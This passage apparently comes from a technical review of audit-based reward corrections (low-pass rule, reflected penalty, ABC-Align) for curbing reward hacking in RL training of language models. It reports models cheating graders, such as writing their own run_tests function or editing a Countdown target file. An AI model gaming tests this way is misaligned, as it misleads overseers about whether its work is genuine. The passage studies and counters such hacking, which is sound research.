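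Suppose a group contains only hacks and ordinary failures. If the expert catches every hack and gives it the same reward as a failure, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero. The audit stops the group from reinforcing the hacks but doesn't discourage them. Li and colleagues therefore use a *reflected penalty* of 2b − a, which is as far below the reward for failure as the reward for a pass is above it. Every advantage in the group then has the opposite sign from the one it would have had without the audit. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the penalty is −1.

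This changes the goal of training, because a hack now counts as worse than an honest failure. Setting T to −1 for hacks would give the corrected reward the same goal. At p = 0.1, an audited hack would then get −19 instead of −9. The residual doubles, so the audit noise from each hack quadruples.

The choice of groups rests on how GRPO rewards rare successes. If the judge accepts k outputs in a group of K and gives the rest the same lower reward, each accepted output has an advantage of

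√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk))

In a group of 16, this value is 3.75 if the judge accepts only one output, 0.97 if it accepts eight, and 0.25 if it accepts fifteen. If the only accepted output is a hack, training therefore reinforces it very strongly, and catching it takes only one audit. Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, describe the same weakness in another group-based method, which deliberately gives rare successes extra weight.

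Li and colleagues' *low-pass rule* works as follows at each training step:

1. Sort the groups by the number of outputs the judge accepted, fewest first, leaving out groups with none.
2. Audit all the accepted outputs in one group after another, until the next group no longer fits in the budget.
3. Audit that group with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of accepted outputs.
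4. Give each hack the expert finds the reflected penalty, without dividing by an audit probability.

Groups late in the order have no chance of an audit, so their hacks keep the full reward. Li and colleagues prove that the rule still gives the lowest expected hack mass among designs that audit whole groups, choose groups only by their number of accepted outputs, and give every caught hack the same fixed reward. The proof requires that an audit never becomes more valuable as the number of accepted outputs rises.

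### The tasks

Li and colleagues tested these methods on two tasks in which a model can game the weak check. In the LeetCode task, from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the model solves programming problems, and the grader runs a function called run_tests. The model can cheat by writing its own version of that function. The problem's real tests serve as the expert.

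*Countdown-Code* (2026) supplies the other task, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model writes both its answer and the target into a file, so it can change the target to match its expression's value. The expert is a program that checks the expression against the original numbers and target.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B, small adapter trained | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, all parameters trained |
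| Outputs per step | 16 prompts × 16 | 32 prompts × 8 |
| Hacks at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Reward if accepted / rejected | 3.5 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Reflected penalty | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Audits, as a share of accepted outputs | 33% | 28% |

Every run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that had already learned to hack. Below, "late hacking" means the average share of outputs in the last ten steps that were hacks. Li and colleagues fixed the methods, the main measure and the decision rule for each comparison in advance. They repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds but ran many of the others with only one.

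### LeetCode

| Method | Seeds | Late hacking | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 1 | 53.4% | 0 |
| Random single outputs, reflected penalty | 3 | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 |
| Random groups, reflected penalty | 3 | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Low-pass rule, reflected penalty | 3 | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Group-level advantage correction | 3 | 0.1–3.4% | 1,394–1,470 |
| Full audit, hacks scored as failures | 3 | 1.4–21.1% | All accepted outputs |
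| Full audit, reflected penalty | 3 | 0.0% | All accepted outputs |

The low-pass rule removed hacking within about ten steps. It also needed about half as many audits as the random methods, because the audit budget is a share of the outputs the judge accepts, and the judge accepts fewer as hacking disappears.

The failure of the random audits says nothing against the corrected reward, because these runs didn't divide by the audit probability. At p = 0.33, a hack earned 3.5 two thirds of the time and −2.5 otherwise, an average of about 1.5. An ordinary failure earned 0.5, so hacking still paid. With an unweighted reflected penalty, random audits have to cover more than half of the accepted outputs before a hack earns less on average than a failure. (This calculation ignores the division by the standard deviation, so it is only a guide.)

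The low-pass rule avoids this problem by concentrating its audits, but only if the budget is large enough. Li and colleagues found that auditing 20% of accepted outputs suppressed late hacking, but at 10% it was 40.2% and 45.0% in two seeds. When they kept the 10% budget but multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, late hacking fell to 0.04%. The group-level correction, which multiplies by 1/q, also worked at 10%, with 0.8% late hacking. These last two results each come from a single seed, but they suggest that weighting matters most when audits are scarce.

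Without the reflected penalty, choosing which groups to audit by pass rate didn't help. Auditing the eight groups with the lowest pass rates at each step and scoring hacks as failures left late hacking at 46.4%, compared with 42.5% for eight random groups. Hacks then spread to groups that were rarely audited because the judge accepted most of their outputs. With the penalty, the same rule reduced late hacking to 0.04%.

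On test problems that weren't used in training, the models trained with random group audits hacked in 49 to 62% of their answers, and the low-pass models in 0.3% or less. The share of correct answers hardly differed. Most correct answers from the randomly audited models also contained a test function the model had written itself, so these models often cheated even when they could solve the problem.

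### Countdown-Code

Only the Countdown-Code experiments use the corrected reward. Its main version targets the reflected penalty and, as the theory requires, omits the division by the standard deviation. The table shows results for seed 1, which covers the most methods. "Late correct" is the share of outputs in the last ten steps that are correct.

| Method | Late hacking | Late correct | Audits |
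|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups, reflected penalty | 50.1% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
| Low-pass rule | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Low-pass rule, no division | 0.0% | 54.3% | 1,559 |
| Corrected reward, reflected penalty | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Corrected reward, hacks scored as failures | 14.7% | 36.6% | 1,660 |
| Corrected reward, reflected penalty, with division | 19.1% | 42.5% | 1,832 |
| Group-level advantage correction | 2.2% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
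| Full audit, reflected penalty | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

The corrected reward kept late hacking below 1% in all three seeds. Adding the division raised late hacking to 19.06%. This increase is expected from the eight-output example, since the average push against hacks almost vanishes in such groups.

The run with 14.73% late hacking is the closest to the plain corrected reward, where T is the expert's verdict. Its rewards are unbiased, so the remaining hacks aren't evidence of a fault in the correction. A full audit with the same verdicts also left up to 21% late hacking on LeetCode. When hacks count as ordinary failures, training on a group with no correct answers doesn't, on average, favor honest failures over hacks. A developer who wants hacks to disappear quickly may therefore need a target that penalizes them.

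An adapted version of Moya and colleagues' projected audit correction did much worse here than in their toy task, with 64.8% late hacking. A rule that used the true labels to choose which groups to audit matched the low-pass rule with only 648 audits, so selection could be improved.

Both unbiased corrections lost accuracy on 1,000 test problems. The next table gives the percentage-point difference between their accuracy and the low-pass rule's in the same seed.

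| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward, reflected penalty | −6.1 | −11.8 | −7.3 |
| Group-level advantage correction | −8.0 | −11.5 | −10.0 |
| Group-level correction, audits reallocated | −1.2 | – | – |
| Full audit, reflected penalty | +2.1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |

In seeds 2 and 3, for example, the low-pass models got about 52% of the test answers right, while the corrected-reward models got 41% and 45%. The length limit doesn't explain the gap, because only 9 of the corrected-reward models' 1,779 unfinished answers became correct when allowed to continue to twice the limit.

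The missing division doesn't explain it either. The low-pass rule without the division scored 14.0 and 9.4 points higher than the corrected reward in the two seeds where Li and colleagues tested it. In all three seeds, it also produced more correct outputs during training than the same rule with the division. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), another study of Countdown problems, likewise found that the division generally lowered final performance.

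### Did noise cause the loss of accuracy?

Li and colleagues conclude that the unbiased corrections lost accuracy because of randomness in the updates and the way they allocated the audits, rather than because the intended update was itself a bad one.

The full audit is good evidence against that alternative. On any given batch, it has the same average gradient as the group-level correction, and it used the same penalty, but its models scored about 8 to 12 points higher on the test problems. The low-pass rule came within about two points of the full audit with 28% as many audits, although its updates are biased. On this task, a biased update with little noise gave a better model than an unbiased update with a lot of noise.

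To test this more directly, Li and colleagues kept the group-level correction and changed only the audit probabilities. They raised the probability for groups with few accepted outputs and lowered it for groups with many, keeping every probability at or above 10%. The average update on a given batch stays the same because the software divides by the new probabilities. Test accuracy rose by 6.8 points, which recovered most of the loss.

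This control has weaknesses, though. Li and colleagues chose the probabilities using a separate set of 1,000 groups with 5,250 expert checks, about three and a half times the 1,498 audits in the run itself. They also ran the control only in seed 1. In that seed, 23.4% of the uniform correction's test answers were unreadable, nearly all because they hit the length limit, and its finished answers were more accurate than the low-pass rule's. In the other two seeds, few answers were unreadable, and the uniform correction's finished answers were 10 to 11 points less accurate than the low-pass rule's. The control therefore doesn't show that reallocating the audits would have helped in those seeds.

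It is also unclear how the noise harms training. All the runs clipped long gradients and used the AdamW optimizer, so equal average gradients don't guarantee equal average changes in the parameters. If clipping shrinks the gradients from the batches with the largest corrections, noise in the gradient biases the update. The experiments can't separate this effect from the harm that random steps do by themselves, and Li and colleagues say they haven't identified which part of the randomness is harmful.

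The average update still seems to determine whether hacking persists. Li and colleagues calculated the hack mass for 39 runs from the model's state at the start, and its sign correctly predicted the outcome in 33. They recorded 16 of the predictions before the run began, and 13 of those were right. The size of the hack mass was less informative. A more elaborate audit rule gave a lower hack mass than the low-pass rule on recorded batches, but from the same starting point it ended with more late hacking (47.8% compared with 31.3%).

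With three seeds, even the main accuracy result is statistically modest. The corrected reward led to lower accuracy than the low-pass rule, with a p-value of 0.040 on the test problems and 0.055 during training. On LeetCode, the group-level correction showed no detectable loss of accuracy, but the test had little power to detect one, because accuracy barely moved even when half the outputs were hacks.

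The models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and 40 steps are too few to show whether hacking would return. In both tasks, the expert was a reliable program that could check every output, and the weak check never rejected a correct answer. A language model as judge would also reject some correct answers. A human expert would make mistakes and would probably check a smaller share of outputs. Lowering the audit probability from 28% to the running example's 10% makes the audit noise 3.5 times as large for the same residuals.

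## Weakening the correction to reduce noise

In the Countdown-Code runs of Li and colleagues, the unbiased corrections produced less accurate models than the low-pass rule, which accepts some bias in exchange for low noise. Another way to make that trade is to apply only part of the correction:

R = J + a(Z/p)(T − J)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The reward averages (1 − a)J + aT over the random choice of whether to audit, so a = 1 gives the corrected reward and a = 0 gives the judge's score alone. At a = 0.5 and p = 0.1, a hack gets −4 if the expert audits it and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.5.

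The argument for weakening the correction starts from the formula for an estimate's mean squared error, bias² + variance. Halving the correction brings back half of the judge's bias but removes three quarters of the variance from audit noise, because that variance is proportional to the square of the correction's weight, a. With few audits, this variance can be the larger part of the error.

The best value of a depends on how many outputs the error is averaged over. For a single output in the running example, the reward's mean squared error is 0.1 × [(1 − a)² + 9a²], which is smallest at a = 0.1. This equals p, so a and p cancel and the reward becomes J + Z(T − J), which naively replaces the judge's score with the expert's on audited outputs. This minimizes the error for one output, but hacks still receive an average reward of 0.9.

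Training averages over many outputs, which reduces noise but not bias. For example, the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong outputs should be 1 but is 0.8 under the judge. Multiplying the correction by a leaves a squared bias of (1 − a)² × 0.04 in this gap. In a batch of 100 outputs with about 10 audits, the audits add noise of a² × 0.036, so the best a is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.036) = 0.53. The squared error is then 0.019, about half that of either the full correction or the judge alone. With 1,000 outputs and 100 audits, the noise is ten times smaller and the best a is 0.92, which reduces the error by only 8% compared with the full correction.

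Off-policy evaluation has used weakened corrections for years. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (Su, Dimakopoulou et al., 2019) replaces each weight w in the doubly robust estimate with λw/(w² + λ). At λ = 0 only the prediction remains, and a very large λ restores the full correction. The method typically beat existing ones in tests across 108 conditions built from nine datasets.

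For audits, w is 1/p. With λ = 100, an output with a 50% chance of an audit keeps 96% of its correction, one with a 10% chance keeps half, and one with a 2% chance keeps only 4%. This is a sensible way to estimate an average, but in training it would leave hacks with nearly their full reward where audits are rarest.

### The two weights of ABC-Align

Frankel and colleagues developed ABC-Align, short for adaptive bias control, to choose the strength of the correction during training. It puts two weights on the three average gradients of prediction-powered training (G_T and G_J from the expert's and the judge's labels on the small set, U_J from the judge's labels on the large one):

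gradient = G_J + a(G_T − G_J) + b(U_J − G_J)

Fixing a at 1 gives the unbiased family that includes PP-SSL. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives the judge alone. When the expert audits exactly 100 of 1,000 outputs, b = 0.9 gives the gradient of the weakened reward.

Let B be the length of the difference between the judge's average gradient and the expert's. G_J and U_J have the same average, so the last bracket averages zero and b affects only the noise. The size of the bias is (1 − a)B.

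For the full error, let V_T and V_J be the variances of a single example's gradient under the expert's and the judge's labels, and C their covariance. Let n be the number of examples with expert labels and N the number with only the judge's. The mean squared error of the combined gradient is

(1 − a)²B² + [a²V_T + (1 − a − b)²V_J + 2a(1 − a − b)C]/n + b²V_J/N

Since the judge is cheap, N can be very large, which makes the last term negligible. The best b is then 1 − a + aC/V_J, and the error becomes

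(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n, where S = V_T − C²/V_J

S is the part of the variance in the expert's gradients that the judge's gradients can't predict, and S/n is the variance floor for unbiased methods. The error is smallest at

a = B²/(B² + S/n)

where it equals a × S/n.

Suppose B² = 0.01, S = 1 and n = 16. Then S/n is 0.0625 and the best a is 0.01/0.0725, or about 0.14. With this a, the squared error is about 0.0086, compared with 0.0625 for the best unbiased gradient.

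| Expert labels (n) | Best a | Error, judge alone | Error, best unbiased | Error, best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.0100 | 0.0625 | 0.0086 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

The sevenfold improvement in the first row comes almost entirely from relying on the judge's scores. With no expert labels, the error would be 0.01. The 16 labels reduce it by only 14%, and 86% of the judge's bias remains. Compared with the better of full correction and no correction, weakening the correction helps most in the middle row, where the judge's squared bias equals the noise from the audits.

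### Estimating the weights during training

Nobody knows B or S in advance. When ABC-Align trains on a fixed dataset, it starts with expert labels only (a = 1, b = 0) and adjusts both weights after every step. PP-SSL's rule of shortening the gradient doesn't work for a, because changing a also changes the average gradient, which could get shorter just by becoming more biased.

Write g for the true gradient and H for the dot product of g with the judge's bias. The average squared length of the combined gradient is then

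|g|² + 2(1 − a)H + mean squared error

ABC-Align estimates the middle term and subtracts it, so that minimizing what is left minimizes the error. To estimate H, it splits the expert-labelled examples into two halves and multiplies the expert's gradient from one half by the difference between the judge's and the expert's gradients from the other. The halves are independent, so their noise is uncorrelated. Frankel and colleagues prove that the average error over T steps is within a term of order 1/√T of the error with the best fixed pair of weights.

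In GRPO the model writes new outputs at every step, so the best weights can change during training. ABC-Align therefore re-estimates B², V_T, V_J and C from each batch and puts them into the formula for a. The estimate of B² is the dot product of the judge–expert differences in the two halves, or zero if that product is negative. Because a is computed from the same labels it multiplies, the error formula doesn't exactly describe the resulting update. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that computing a from the previous step's labels would solve the problem, though the estimates would then be one step old.

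In GRPO, it also matters whether the rewards are mixed before or after they are normalized, because dividing by the standard deviation is nonlinear. In the earlier group of four with one correct answer and one hack, mixing the expert's and the judge's rewards equally gives 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and normalizing these gives the hack an advantage of 0.26. Normalizing the two sets of rewards separately and then averaging gives the hack (−0.5 + 0.87)/2 = 0.18. The proof that the bias equals (1 − a)B requires a weighted sum of two gradients, which only the second method produces.

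ABC-Align normalizes each reward separately, so the expert has to score every output in the selected groups. It reduces to the group-level advantage correction when a = 1 and b is the share of groups without an audit. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a judge on several rewards and also normalizes each one before adding them, in that case to stop the combined signal from collapsing.

### Experiments with ABC-Align

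Frankel and colleagues began with simulated preferences that depend on 20 features. They used 50 expert-labelled pairs and 5,000 pairs labelled by a judge whose feature weights were slightly wrong. When the judge was fairly accurate, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the judge alone. It also beat the unbiased methods, mostly on pairs where the two options were close. Even the most biased judge in this test was only mildly biased, since its weights were about 13 degrees away from the true ones, which changes the preferred option in about 7% of pairs.

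They then trained language models in three ways. The baselines were the trusted labels alone, both kinds of label pooled without correction, and PP-SSL.

| Experiment | Model | Trusted labels | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scoring layer only | 1, 5 or 10% of about 78,000 pairs | Trusted labels with 5, 10 or 20% flipped |
| DPO | Llama-3.2-3B, all parameters | 5, 10 or 30% of about 58,000 pairs | Trusted labels with 10% flipped |
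| GRPO | Llama-3.2-3B, all parameters | 5, 10 or 30% of mathematics prompts | Noisy reward model |

The reward model's accuracy is how often it preferred the right answer in held-out pairs. In the hardest setting, with about 780 trusted labels and 20% flips, ABC-Align reached 0.77, compared with 0.70 for PP-SSL and 0.64 for the trusted labels alone. With 5% trusted labels and 10% flips, ABC-Align also beat PP-SSL by 2.2 to 3.9 points on four measures from outside benchmarks.

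To measure how much of this lead comes from accepting bias, Frankel and colleagues also held the weights fixed throughout training, again with 5% trusted labels and 10% flips. The best biased setting (a ≈ 0.2) scored 0.69, and the best unbiased one scored 0.67. With automatic tuning, ABC-Align scored 0.68 and PP-SSL scored 0.64. Most of the gap between the two automatic methods therefore came from PP-SSL's poor tuning. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main test, where ABC-Align scored 0.77 with fewer trusted labels and a worse judge.

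Random flips are an easy test for a method that relies on the judge, because they don't teach the model to favor long or polished answers. A second test, with 5% trusted labels, used real reward models as judges, whose errors depended on style, such as length and formatting.

| Judge | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
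| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

ABC-Align performed best with every judge, which is better evidence than the flips. The last row is puzzling, though, because a judge that agrees with the trusted labels half the time should provide little information, yet using it added five points. Perhaps the weakened correction acts as regularization. If so, some of the gain in the other rows may also come from regularization rather than from the judge's information.

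In the DPO experiment, accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model's own probabilities favour the preferred answer. It doesn't measure the quality of the answers the model writes.

| Trusted labels | Trusted only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The GRPO experiment is the closest to audited training. The model wrote eight answers to each school mathematics problem, and the trusted scores came from checkable answers rather than from people. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of held-out problems when 5% of the prompts had trusted scores, and 75.2% when 30% did. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind, and the other two baselines were lower still. None of the three main comparisons included training on the judge alone, which is the closest competitor in the worked case with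 16 labels.

### Bias over many steps

The formula for a minimizes the error of one update, but a training run has hundreds of updates. Noise partly cancels over many steps, so a constant bias matters more as the run goes on. In the case with B² = 0.01 and 16 expert labels per step, suppose the gradients stay roughly the same for 100 steps. Averaged over those steps, the full correction has a squared error of 0.0625/100, or about 0.0006. With a = 0.14 the error is 0.0074, about twelve times as large, and nearly all of it is bias. The full correction has the smaller error after about eight steps. The best constant value of a for all 100 steps is 0.94.

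Frankel and colleagues' own convergence theorem has the same structure. Let η be the step size, β a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, and Δ the amount by which the starting loss exceeds its minimum. Over T steps, the average squared length of the true gradient, which would be zero at an optimum, is at most

2Δ/(ηT) + average squared bias + ηβ × average variance

Smaller steps shrink the variance term but not the bias term. The one-step optimum weights them equally, which is right only if ηβ = 1. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) states this condition for a similar method. At ηβ = 0.1, the best value of a in the worked case rises from 0.14 to 0.62.

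*Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) explains that gradient methods with a bias of fixed size are usually guaranteed only to get near the optimum. For strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026) proves that an error proportional to the squared bias remains even as the noise fades. A short run may stop before this error matters, so a weak correction suits short runs better than long ones.

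### Hacks under a weak correction

The bias also changes as the model learns. Under the weakened reward, a hack receives an average reward of 1 − a, and training makes it more common whenever that exceeds the average reward for the prompt. On easy prompts, where the model usually earns 0.9, a = 0.2 is enough to discourage hacks. On a hard prompt, where the model has few honest ways to earn a reward and averages only 0.1, hacks spread unless a is above 0.9.

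As hacks spread, the judge's bias grows. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) describes this mechanism, in which optimizing an imperfect preference signal shifts weight toward cases where the signal is biased and so widens the gap between it and the true goal.

Re-estimating a at every step partly solves the problem. If B² rises from 0.01 to 0.25 in the worked case, the best a rises from 0.14 to 0.8, and a hack's average reward falls from 0.86 to 0.2. But the correction gets stronger only after hacks have become common enough to raise B.

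### Measuring the bias with few audits

Re-estimation also needs a good estimate of B, which must come from the same few audits whose noise motivated weakening the correction. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for a single number, such as the effect of a drug. It shows that no way of combining an unbiased estimate with a possibly biased one beats the unbiased estimate alone at every level of bias.

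In one simulation, their own rule helped as long as the bias was below about two standard errors of the unbiased estimate. Most of the rules they compared did the most harm when the bias was three to five standard errors, which is large enough to matter but still hard to detect. In the worked case, the judge's bias is only 0.4 standard errors in a single step. Over 100 steps, the standard error shrinks by a factor of ten, so the same bias equals four standard errors.

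Weakening the correction is easier to justify when the estimate has many components. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (Rosenman, Basse and colleagues, 2020) proves that an estimate with an estimated weight can have a lower total squared error than the unbiased estimate, whatever the bias, provided that no component accounts for more than a quarter of the total variance. This helps ABC-Align, because a gradient has billions of components. However, Oberst and colleagues point out that such a guarantee covers only the total error, not the error in any particular component. The part of the gradient that rewards a rare hack can therefore become less accurate even as the total error falls.

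The estimate in the GRPO version can miss rare hacks. Suppose hacks are the judge's only errors, they occur in 5% of the groups, and the expert scores 16 groups per step. Both halves of this sample, with eight groups each, contain a hack in only 11% of steps. In all other steps, the judge and the expert agree on every group in at least one half, so the estimate of B² is zero, and so is a. The model then trains on the judge's rewards alone, even if the expert has caught a hack in the other half. Averaging the estimate over several steps would reduce this problem.

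### Spreading the correction over later steps

In an appendix, Frankel and colleagues propose a variant that removes the bias without giving up the low noise. It keeps a running average m of the difference between the judge's and the expert's gradients:

new m = (1 − γ)m + γ(G_J − G_T)

At each step, the software subtracts (1 − a)m from the ABC-Align gradient, where m comes from earlier batches. If m equals the judge's true bias, the update is unbiased for any a. The paper calls this a two-timescale method because m has to adapt faster than the model changes.

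The variant delays most of the correction instead of discarding it. With a = 0.14 and γ = 0.05, an audit contributes 14% of its correction immediately, about 4% at the next step, and slightly less at each step after that. If a stays constant, the contributions eventually sum to the full correction. This answers the objection that bias accumulates, as long as the judge's bias changes slowly. If a new hack appears suddenly, m reflects only about 40% of the resulting bias after ten steps, and the hack is still partly over-rewarded until m catches up.

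Frankel and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the average squared length of the true gradient shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), with no remainder from the judge's bias. The proof assumes that the bias changes smoothly with the parameters and that the gradients stay bounded. The method has to store one extra vector as large as the gradient. They report no experiments with this variant. They tested step-by-step re-estimation in the GRPO experiment, but that experiment measured accuracy on mathematics problems, so it doesn't show whether a weakened correction keeps hacks from spreading.
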